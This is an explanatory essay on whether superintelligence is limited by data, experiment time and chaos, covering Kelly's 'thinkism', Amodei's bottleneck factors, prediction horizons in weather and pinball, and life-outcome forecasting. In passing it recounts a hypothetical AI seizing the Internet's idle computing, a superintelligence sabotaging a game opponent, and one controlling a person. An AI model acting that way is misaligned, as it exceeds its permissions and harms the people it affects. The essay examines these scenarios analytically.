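# Limits on what intelligence alone can achieve without experiment and action

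## The claim that thinking is not enough

The limits of intelligence alone are limits on what a reasoner can achieve by thinking, without running experiments or acting on the world. The subject comes up mostly in arguments about superintelligence, meaning a reasoner far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks but still bound by physical law. Some writers expect such a reasoner to remake science and industry within days of arriving, while others expect it to spend much of its time waiting for results. Who is right affects how soon artificial intelligence (AI) could do great good and how much warning people would get if it did harm.

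The sceptics' best-known word, "thinkism", comes from an essay of that name that Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, posted on his website The Technium on 29 September 2008. The essay attacks a story in which an AI passes human intelligence and within hours takes over all the idle computing power on the Internet. A few hours later it has learned to design its own proteins, and it emails rush orders for them to a dozen laboratories. A courier delivers the proteins two days later, and once mixed they assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better tiny machines. Kelly attributed the story to believers in the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines push technical progress beyond anything people can imagine, and linked it to an essay from the Singularity Institute, an organisation that promoted the idea. He set the AI's arrival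 on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and wrote that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he thinks confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could discover how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about the whole scientific literature, because the data needed don't exist yet, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take days, months or years, because thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism.

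Kelly sees nothing in physics that forbids a machine smarter than people. He has "no doubt" that one would accelerate science, and he expects it to ask questions no human would ask, but he denies that the results would be instant. His argument doesn't support his conclusion that readers "can relax", because a discovery that takes five years rather than five days may still upend the world.

The story Kelly attacks is also an odd example of pure thought, because the AI in it buys materials, uses laboratories and waits for a courier. But it never fails. No batch comes back wrong, and it never places a second order. Kelly addresses this gap when he says that an intelligence has to build prototypes and have failures, which I think is the best point in the essay.

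Kelly restated the case in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), adding that real experiments tend to yield contradictory data, which then require more experiments. He also acknowledged there that he could be wrong. In a shorter piece, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he wrote that intelligence "is needed but is not sufficient". Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how much besides intelligence a very capable reasoner would need, and how quickly it could get it.

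### The form of the objection

Most versions of the objection share a skeleton:

- A result needs some input besides thought.
- Thought cannot supply that input.
- So beyond some point, more intelligence adds little to the result.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offers an analogy from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. With 100 planes and 60 pilots, it can fly 60 planes at once. Hiring 40 more pilots raises that number to 100, but hiring another thousand doesn't raise it further, because planes have become the limiting factor, the input whose shortage holds back the result when other inputs are plentiful. In the objection that thinking is not enough, intelligence corresponds to the pilots.

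On this view, thinking cannot supply three necessary inputs. The first is foresight. A plan may depend on knowing what a system will do, and chaotic systems magnify small errors so fast that nobody can forecast them in detail for long. The second is data, as in Kelly's example of the missing collider. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, makes a recent version of this argument in slides on AI as a "normal technology", where he says that learning from the internet is over and that AI now "needs to learn by doing". The third is time, because cells take time to grow and machines take time to build.

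The arithmetic holds only if the number of planes stays at 100 and every flight needs a whole plane. A more intelligent agent might get more out of the same input, or find a way to get more input. *Think Twice* (2013), a blog reply to Kelly, raises both possibilities by asking how much data an agent needs to reach a given conclusion and whether experiments can run faster than humans are used to. It suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. That ratio is a conjecture without a worked case to support it, but Kelly's examples don't rule it out.

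The phrase "beyond some point" leaves open where the point lies. It could be just above the best human scientists or enormously far above them. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares superintelligence to a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot for a flame-retardant suit to protect against.

### Amodei's five factors

Amodei wants to ask of each task how much being smarter helps, and on what timescale. He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence: the extra result that extra intelligence brings while the other inputs stay as they are. Amodei lists five factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

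- Speed of the outside world: cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and many experiments must wait for the result of the one before.
- Need for data: where measurements are missing, more intelligence may not make up for them.
- Intrinsic complexity: even a very powerful AI could predict some chaotic or tangled systems only slightly better than people and computers do now.
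- Constraints from humans: laws, habits, clinical-trial rules and governments slow or block things that would work technically.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy.

He rejects two extreme conclusions. The first, that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, ignores the time it takes to build hardware and run biological experiments; intelligence, he writes, "isn't magic fairy dust". Kelly agrees with him on this. But he finds it equally implausible that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising that worry, though he doubts that they fully hold it. He rejects it because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group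 of very smart people would drastically speed up progress, especially if they could make things happen in the world.

This is the judgement of someone who trained in biology and runs an AI company, not a measurement. The list of factors doesn't by itself establish where the truth falls between the extremes. Amodei guesses that the other factors would heavily limit what intelligence could achieve at first, but that over time it could be used to get round them. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once took live animals, or build a bigger particle accelerator. He expects AI that improves AI to matter less than people imagine, because the other inputs would still run short. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts that the factors would be even this limiting. The reader asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way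 round most of these bottlenecks, given many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. That is a fair challenge to anyone who calls a bottleneck permanent, but it doesn't include an estimate of how long getting round one would take.

### What a limit limits

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up limits on what an agent can ever achieve with limits on how fast it can achieve it. The speed of light is a limit of the first kind, because even an agent with a billion years can't send a signal faster than light. The growth rate of a cell culture only limits speed, since an agent that waits for the cells to grow still gets its answer.

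The same obstacle can be a permanent limit or a delay, depending on what the agent can do. Some questions about particles can never be answered by physicists who can't build a collider, but those who can build one may get the missing data after years of work. Kelly's wording doesn't clearly separate the two cases. He writes that "no amount of thinkism" will reveal how cells age, which sounds like a permanent limit, but he concludes that discoveries won't come in a minute, a day or a year, which describes a delay. His examples support a permanent limit only for a mind that never experiments.

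People also confuse a limit on any agent with a limit on an agent's lead over humans. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, describes two ways in which a superintelligence could do little better than people. A task can be so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly. Their example is tic-tac-toe, where two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence facing a careful child draws too. A task can also be so hard that nobody does it well, however intelligent they are. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, for example, a ticket gives the child and the superintelligence the same one-in-a-million chance.

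If *C* is the best performance that physical law and the rules of a task allow, and *h* is the best that humans manage, the available lead over humans is *C* − *h*. The lead is zero in tic-tac-toe, because humans can play perfectly, and in the lottery, because *C* is so low that humans reach it without trying. For other tasks, proving that *C* is finite does not establish how large the lead is. One reader of Heninger and Johnson made this complaint, and imagined an AI that matched ten trillion unusually smart people, all working together at a hundred times human speed. Such an AI would not be omniscient, but it would still have plenty of room to outperform humans.

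Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, likewise separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how easily it could get there. He finds real limits to prediction but still expects AI to improve on humans substantially.

Even if an experiment takes the same time for everyone, a better reasoner could gain a large lead by needing fewer experiments. Suppose a cell experiment takes two weeks and each experiment depends on the last. A team that needs a thousand of them would wait about 38 years. If the conjecture in *Think Twice* held and a better reasoner needed only ten, it would wait 20 weeks.

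### Prediction, control and evidence

Prediction means saying in advance what one will observe, usually with a probability attached. Control means acting to bring about the outcome one wants. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the work of intelligence into these two parts and calls control "steering". It notes that checking a prediction is fairly objective, while steering leaves open which outcome to aim for. People can do one without the other. Astronomers predict eclipses that they can't change, and a driver keeps a car in its lane without forecasting each gust of wind.

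An experiment is a situation that someone sets up to learn from the outcome. Most experiments include an intervention, which means changing one thing on purpose to see what follows. If people who take vitamins live longer, the vitamins may be the cause, or healthier people may be the ones who buy them. Giving vitamins to a random half of a group separates the two explanations, while another year of observing vitamin buyers might not.

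A bit of evidence is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities. One bit cuts eight candidates to four, and three bits leave one. Singling out one possibility among *N* takes log₂ *N* bits, or about 20 bits for a million lottery tickets and about 33 for the eight billion people alive. The lottery player can't reliably pick the winning ticket because nobody has those 20 bits before the draw.

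*Think Twice* counts bits to argue that conclusions may need less data than people suppose. In one study, half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, which comes to about 168 bits. The result is less striking than it first seems, because 168 bits is roughly five times what it takes to pick one person out of everyone alive, and the respondents had seen Napoleon before. Someone who had never seen his face could not learn his name from the same pixels, however long they studied them.

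Thinking can reveal that a recorded fact rules out some possibility, even when slower thinkers missed it. But when two hypotheses fit every recorded fact equally well, more thought can't supply the observation that would distinguish them. A reasoner can prefer the simpler hypothesis, which is often a good guess but may still be wrong.

### What "alone" can mean

Taken literally, intelligence alone means a mind that thinks using only the data it started with. *What about the Singularity?*, a short piece hosted by the University of Michigan, describes a laboratory that switches on a human-level AI at noon on Friday and leaves it until Monday. At a million times human speed, the AI would experience more than 8,200 years in those 72 hours. It might prove a great many theorems in that time, since mathematics requires little outside data. But it could work out how a cell ages only to the extent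 that its data already contained answers nobody had noticed.

Few people who expect a great deal from superintelligence are picturing a mind that can only think. The AI that Amodei describes has no body, but it can order materials, direct experiments, give instructions to people and control laboratory equipment through a computer. Arbital makes the same point with tic-tac-toe. A superintelligence can't beat a careful opponent within the rules, but if it can act in the real world, it may be able to go outside the game. If it badly wanted to win, it might sabotage the opponent.

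Some of the optimists also blur the distinction. In a LessWrong discussion of *Think Twice*, one commenter takes superintelligence to mean "smart enough to do more or less whatever it wants by sheer thinkism", and another replies that this is the standard usage there. That definition assumes that thinking is enough. If superintelligence is bound by physical law, the question stays open, and the answer depends on whether the mind can run experiments. Kelly's argument is close to decisive against a mind that can only think, wherever the data are missing. If the mind has a laboratory and a budget, the argument becomes one about how many attempts a result takes and how long each attempt lasts.

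## How far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Even if the system's rules involve no randomness, a forecaster who knows them perfectly but knows the starting state only approximately can still fail to predict what the system will do. How long a forecast stays accurate depends on how small the initial errors are and how fast they grow.

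### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the rate at which small errors grow. If a forecaster's starting error is δ₀, the error after a time *t* is about

δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

Let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast fails at the time *T* when the error reaches Δ. Putting Δ on the left-hand side and solving for *T* gives

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

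If Δ is the typical difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, *T* is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. The formula gives only an estimate, because errors grow more slowly as they approach Δ.

Suppose errors double every day, which makes λ about 0.69 per day, and the starting error is a thousandth of what the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast then lasts about 10 days. With instruments a thousand times more precise, it lasts 20 days, and with another thousandfold gain, it lasts 30. The horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision. Halving the starting error takes one more bit of information about the system's state and extends the forecast by one doubling time.

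Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns" in their essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience*. They note that short-range weather forecasts have improved at a roughly linear pace, and guess that this is because people spend exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder.

A chaotic system can have a long prediction horizon. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. The growth rate λ is an average, and a system can be more predictable from some starting states than from others.

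### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) works through a simple case for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. A ball bounces off the disks without losing speed, and a player wants to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible.

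Take two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d*b* apart, where *b* is how far a path lies from the line through the disk's centre. A ball hits the disk at an angle θ from the head-on point, and *b* = *R* sin θ. The two points of impact therefore differ by an angle dθ = d*b* / (*R* cos θ). Because a ball leaves a disk at the same angle at which it arrived, the two outgoing paths differ in direction by 2dθ. The balls travel at least *L* before they reach the next disk, and by then they are at least 2*L* dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

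new gap ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × old gap = 5 × old gap

An atom-sized difference (10⁻¹⁰ metres) between the paths of two balls grows to 2.4 cm in 12 bounces, an increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. If one ball were then heading for the centre of a disk, the other would miss it completely.

Here, λ in the horizon formula is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce, and the tolerated error is about 2 cm. A player who can place the ball to within 0.1 mm can foresee about 3 bounces. Placing it a thousand times more precisely adds about 4. A superintelligence that could place it to within an atom's width would foresee 12, and its lead of about nine bounces would come from better machinery. These figures err on the high side, because the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce and the calculation ignores errors in the ball's initial velocity.

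Heninger claims that nobody could locate the ball more precisely than an atom's width even in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes velocity less certain as position becomes more certain. This overstates the quantum limit for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between the two uncertainties leaves an error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom, which would extend the horizon to about 22 bounces. Heat and the roughness of real surfaces would spoil the forecast sooner, so 12 is a reasonable practical figure, but it isn't a law of physics. There is still a ceiling after this correction, since making the best possible starting measurement ten million times more precise adds only ten bounces. Treating the ball as a quantum wave doesn't help either. Heninger explains that the wave spreads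 out at the same exponential rate as the ordinary error, until there is some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere on the table.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

Measuring a pinball's starting position and speed more precisely always lets a player predict a few more bounces. In turbulent flow, extra precision may eventually stop extending the prediction. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that in certain fluids, two almost identical states become as different as two random ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference.

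Air moves in eddies of many sizes at once. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, recounts how Lorenz explained in a 1972 talk why this limits forecasts. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system, which may be 1,000 km across, double in about three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies below the clouds faster still. The errors also spread from small eddies to large ones. Measurements of smaller eddies therefore go out of date sooner.

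Palmer, a climate physicist at Oxford, illustrates this with a sum. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and ignores differences within each box. Suppose that with perfect observations it gives good forecasts for 7 days. Halving the width of the boxes brings smaller eddies into the model, but if errors in those eddies grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. If this goes on forever, the total is

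7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 7 × 2 = 14 days

Five halvings bring the forecast within a quarter of a day of the limit. If errors grew equally fast at every scale, each halving would add another 7 days, and the horizon would rise with the logarithm of precision, as it does in pinball. The limit is finite because errors grow faster at smaller scales, and its length depends on how much faster. Palmer chose the ratio of one half between successive gains as an example. In Andrey Kolmogorov's standard theory of turbulence, the lifetime of an eddy shrinks with the two-thirds power of its size, which makes the ratio about 0.63 and the limit about 19 days.

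In *The real butterfly effect* (2014), Palmer and two colleagues argue that when Lorenz spoke of a butterfly's wings, he meant this absolute barrier, not the milder sensitivity of simple chaotic systems. Lorenz's 1963 model has the milder kind, so a forecaster can predict it as far ahead as desired by making the starting error small enough.

It is less certain that the atmosphere fits the 1969 model than the sum suggests. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the main objection, that the model's equations describe two-dimensional flow while its best-known results assume a spread of energy across eddy sizes usually associated with three dimensions. The difference matters because predictability appears to have an intrinsic limit in three-dimensional turbulence but not in two-dimensional turbulence, as Snyder (2004) reports in *On the predictability of flows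 with many scales*. Large weather systems are so much wider than they are tall that they behave somewhat like two-dimensional flows. *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues that in two dimensions the interaction of many eddies can even make the large-scale motion more predictable.

In practice, errors in large-scale weather patterns may limit forecasts more than errors in the smallest eddies. Durran and Gingrich (2014) looked at forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest errors were in the large-scale patterns from the start. If that is typical, measuring those patterns better would still improve forecasts.

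The barrier is also unproven. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, imply such a barrier. In real air, friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the ordinary logarithmic formula would apply again for an agent that could measure everything below that size. But errors at that scale grow so fast that a thousandfold improvement in precision would extend the forecast by only seconds or minutes.

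### Where weather forecasting stands

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't give the rate, which has been estimated from models. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

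Vonich and Hakim also summarise the newer estimates. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that a tenfold cut in current forecasts' starting errors would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Other researchers ran detailed models twice from nearly identical starts, assuming the model was perfect. The two runs became as different as they could get after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averages of many forecasts keep some skill for about 23 days, because averaging cancels some of the random errors.

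Heninger and Johnson estimate that current weather forecasts are useful for about 10 days. If the conventional estimates are right, a superintelligence with far better instruments could forecast weather in the middle latitudes about a week further ahead than today's forecasters. The extra week would be valuable to farmers and shipping companies, but it is a small advantage for a system that may be vastly more capable.

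### AI models that miss the butterfly

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. On many common measures they beat the best physics-based models, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Their success is a reason to be wary of confident claims about limits, since one earlier estimate was that forecasting from data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that such estimates assumed a forecaster who searches the records for a day like today and copies what followed. A neural network instead learns a general rule that also applies to days unlike any in the records.

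But these models don't reproduce the growth of very small errors. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig took a realistic starting error, divided it by 1,000, and followed its growth in a physics-based model and in Pangu-Weather, an AI model. According to Palmer, the tiny errors grew explosively in the physics-based model, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but barely grew in the AI model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four more recent AI models. Errors did spread to larger scales in these models, but still without the rapid early growth.

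Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the gap to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a simple artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones, training twelve identical networks on records that varied in completeness. The networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect. The network trained on the complete record reproduced the explosive growth of errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Because the fast variables were left out, the first group had learned a calmer system, with a Lyapunov exponent about eight times smaller than the true one.

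Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. It comes in four versions, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version had no butterfly effect and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, whereas the 1-hour version had rapid, butterfly-like error growth and gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial system, because the 1-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to cover a day and each step can add its own error. The researchers avoid calling what they saw in Pangu-Weather the real butterfly effect.

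An AI model trained to run the weather backwards predicted past weather with useful skill for 6.5 days. Physics-based equations fail at this almost at once, because running friction in reverse makes small errors grow very fast. An AI model that can do it has learned a smoother atmosphere than the real one, so slow error growth in such a model is poor evidence that errors grow slowly in the real atmosphere.

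### The disputed 30-day forecasts

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Working in hindsight, they ran a forecast from each of 732 starting times in 2020, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, lengthening the forecast as they went. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a subset of 61 forecasts that they adjusted over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some detectable skill lasted 33.

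Forecasts from every starting time improved, and the adjustments to the starting conditions were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. On average, the adjustments strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests the weather records understate. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns may be predictable for at least this long, and that fast-growing errors in small eddies may affect those patterns only weakly.

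Adjusting the starting conditions can compensate for errors in the model as well as in the data. If GraphCast moves storms too slowly, placing each storm a little too far ahead at the start will improve the forecast but make the starting conditions less accurate. More accurate starting conditions should help any good model. When Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather from their adjusted conditions, the largest reduction in its error was 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same point. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all of the adjusted information, which explains some of the gap but probably not all.

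A follow-up study weakens the case further. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, kept the starting state fixed and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself, again fitting each forecast to weather that had already happened. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a good fit whether the starting state or the model was wrong. Allowing a separate correction to the model for each day raised the reduction to 87%, but such flexible corrections are more likely to fit the quirks of one stretch of weather. They write that this "raises uncertainty" about their earlier reading of the 30-day result.

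They also tried accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. Under that rule, the new starting conditions alone cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, while the gain in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. This suggests that much of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast. Some of the rest may not be real either, because two models trained on the same records may share mistakes.

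Even if the starting conditions for the 30-day forecasts were entirely genuine, nobody could have found them without knowing the weather that followed. Errors inside GraphCast double about once a day, so by the horizon formula a 30-day forecast needs a starting error of roughly a billionth of the error tolerated in the forecast. The best measurement that Heninger and Johnson cite, of the electron's magnetism, is about that precise, and a forecaster would need the same precision for the whole atmosphere at once. The result may raise the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, but it doesn't give a superintelligence a way to reach that limit.

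### From horizons to capped intelligence

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue for ceilings on what any intelligence can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many systems that people care about are chaotic.
2. Some uncertainty about the state of such a system always remains.
3. So nobody can reliably predict it in detail beyond some horizon, and better measurement extends the horizon only slowly.
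4. Without better predictions to plan with, intelligence becomes much less useful.
5. So these systems put a low ceiling on what even a superintelligence can do with them.

They apply this to particular abilities and accept that a superintelligence would have plenty of room above humans in many others.

One critic of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), a machine-learning researcher, reaches a broader conclusion by starting from errors in models:

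1. Intelligent decisions depend on predicting their consequences.
2. The world is too complex to compute exactly, so any predictor has to work with a simplified model.
3. A simplified model differs from the world in unknown ways. Its errors build up over time, and reducing them takes exponentially more computation.
4. So beyond some point in the future, more computing power no longer improves the prediction.
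5. So intelligence itself levels off.

The critic compares this to Sadi Carnot's limit on the efficiency of heat engines, but expects the levelling-off to come far above human intelligence, so a very large lead is still possible.

Both arguments also assume that acting well requires detailed prediction. This is doubtful even in pinball, where experts score by keeping the ball away from the parts of the table where they can't predict its path. The other premises are about prediction itself, and some are better supported than others.

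The safest premise is that some uncertainty always remains. Instruments have finite precision, outside influences disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise. The premise that many important systems are chaotic needs more care, because the effect of chaos on a plan depends on how far ahead the plan looks compared with the prediction horizon. A ten-day horizon is no obstacle to a captain choosing tomorrow's route. Heninger and Johnson also admit that chaos is harder to establish in messy systems than in their simple examples, and they leave open how far it governs the human brain.

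Weather forecasting counts against the claim that better models always take exponentially more computation. AI models forecast better than physics-based ones with far less computing, and in experiments by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, simplified models beat complete ones. Choosing what to leave out is part of intelligence, and a good choice can extend forecasts of the large patterns that people mostly care about. But it hasn't removed the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted, and the best real-time forecasts of daily weather still lose their accuracy after a week or two.

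### What stays predictable

The statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its details can't. *Deterministic nonperiodic flow*, Lorenz's 1963 paper, notes that turbulence often has regular statistics despite its irregular details. Nobody can predict where a ball on Heninger's table will be after 30 bounces, but someone who had watched ten thousand launches could predict quite accurately what share of the next ten thousand balls would survive five bounces. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

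Some regularities are harder to find. For example, the energy spectrum of a fluid describes how its energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. In three-dimensional turbulence, the spectrum follows much the same curve however the individual eddies move. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might discover similar patterns that people have missed.

Forecasters also use statistics within the horizon. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions and see how far the results spread. If 40 of the 50 show a flood, the forecaster can report a chance of roughly 80%. Palmer describes how relief agencies, which used to wait for the disaster, now send food and medicine when the forecast probability passes a threshold set in advance. *Predictability and Chaos* (2003) reports that such forecasts already had economic value well into the second week.

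Predictions of a chaotic system's statistics can also fail. Heninger and Johnson describe systems whose statistics change unpredictably over time, and others that settle into quite different long-run behaviour depending on how they start. A long record of such a system's past behaviour may be a poor guide to its future.

Even when a chaotic system's statistics are stable, people don't yet predict them as well as they could. Many climate models have long-term errors, which Palmer attributes partly to the fixed formulas the models use for eddies too small to compute. A better reasoner could improve those formulas without forecasting individual storms.

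## Whether people and societies can be predicted

Weather forecasters know the equations that air obeys, so they can estimate how fast errors grow and how far ahead any forecast could reach. Nobody has such equations for a person or a society, so the case for a limit on predicting them rests on studies of nerve cells, the records of people who make predictions for a living, and contests between forecasters. People and societies are plainly hard to predict, but it is much less clear how much of that difficulty a better forecaster would still face.

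### Chaos in the brain

*Chaos in Humans* (Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) collects evidence that neurons can behave chaotically. The standard model of the squid's giant nerve fibre has four variables and can produce steady, repeating or chaotic activity, depending on the conditions. Experiments on the real fibre show similar behaviour, although some used electrical or chemical stimulation very different from anything in a living animal. Networks of neurons, such as the retina, can be chaotic too. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, its responses alternate. Above 12, the pattern repeats only every four flashes, and above 15 it becomes chaotic and people report a flicker.

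The evidence on whole brains is harder to interpret. Each electrode on the scalp records millions of neurons at once. During an epileptic seizure the recordings are clearly chaotic, and errors in forecasting them double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. By the horizon formula, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only three to five seconds to the forecast. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise.

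Heninger and Johnson acknowledge in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that nobody yet knows whether the brain is mostly chaotic, or whether chaos magnifies uncertainty from atoms up to behaviour. Small disturbances might average out at some level in between, such as the firing of neurons. They still think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour unpredictable, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for long.

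That may be right, but it leaves a lot of behaviour predictable. A woman's brain activity may be impossible to forecast from one second to the next even though she leaves for work at eight every weekday. Chaos would spoil a superintelligence's plans only if it affected the choices those plans depend on, and nobody has shown which choices those are.

Heninger has less evidence about whole societies. Traffic can flow chaotically. Some studies report chaos in financial markets, but he is sceptical of these studies, partly because traders who found a pattern would exploit it until it disappeared.

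### Removable and permanent uncertainty

Statisticians often call uncertainty "epistemic" if more data or a better model would remove it, and "aleatory" if nothing would. A poor forecasting record doesn't show which kind is present. Suppose one machine prints random digits generated by radioactive decay, and another prints the digits of π, starting from the millionth. Someone who doesn't recognise π will guess about one digit in ten correctly on either machine. Someone who does will predict every digit of π, but still only about a tenth of the decay digits.

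Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split forecasting errors in a similar way. Let *X* be everything a forecaster has on record about a person, *Y* the outcome, and *f*(*X*) the prediction. The average squared error is then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²]

The term E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] is the irreducible error, which measures how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. The remaining term is the learning error, which measures how far the prediction is from the average outcome for those people. If two pupils have identical records but one will have an average grade of 2 and the other a 4, the best prediction for both is 3, which gives a squared error of 1. An algorithm that predicts 3.5 has squared errors of 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. Of this,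 1 is irreducible error and 0.25 is learning error.

The irreducible error is fixed only while the forecaster's records stay the same. If the forecaster learns that one of the two pupils has a sick parent, their records are no longer identical, and the error may fall. Records of more people reduce only the learning error. More facts about each person reduce the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the forecaster has to work out more relationships from the same number of people.

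### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes from unusually rich data. The data came from a long-running study of thousands of children born around 2000 in large American cities, which included surveys of the children, their parents and their teachers. The organisers gave 160 teams the records up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and layoff. They scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld from the teams.

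The results were poor. To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child and could learn from 2,121 children whose later grades they knew. The best entry scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average every time and 1 is perfect prediction. Matthew Salganik and colleagues, who ran the challenge, reported in 2020 that the best entries were only slightly better than a simple model with four predictors. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a paper on measuring predictive accuracy, notes that the teams used different methods, with some building their models on theory and earlier research and others starting with many variables.

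However, 2,121 children are very few to learn from when there are so many facts about each. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts and considered only their separate effects and the effects of pairs, there would still be 500,500 numbers to estimate. All 160 teams faced this shortage, so their shared failure can't show how well a forecaster would do with data on millions of children.

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the algorithms had missed, deliberately including many children whose grades were far from the best prediction. A boy they call Charles took online classes from his basement for one term and often played video games there. His grades averaged 1.75 that term, against a prediction of 3.15, and recovered after his mother banned him from the basement. Another child, Bella, struggled at school after her father died unexpectedly. Both events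 happened after age nine, so the records couldn't include them.

Other causes already existed and could have been found. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when her mother was in trouble. The survey hadn't measured that kind of help. Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options, but this answer couldn't convey how bad their fights were.

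None of these cases clearly involves permanent uncertainty. Nobody could have known when Charles was nine that he would spend a term in the basement, but anyone who visited the house that term would have seen it. Lundberg and colleagues expect low accuracy to be normal when researchers predict lives from long-running surveys, though they describe this as speculation that needs testing.

Other studies show how much prediction depends on the data. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best algorithm used core social and demographic facts to predict how long individuals would live. It scored just 0.013, and most of its predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. A doctor who knew that someone had advanced cancer could predict that person's lifespan far better. In *Large language models predict cognition and education*, AI models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict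 the writers' cognitive ability and education. The models did about as well as genetic data or expert assessment, or better. The essays were decades old, but they contained useful information that forecasters had lacked the tools to extract.

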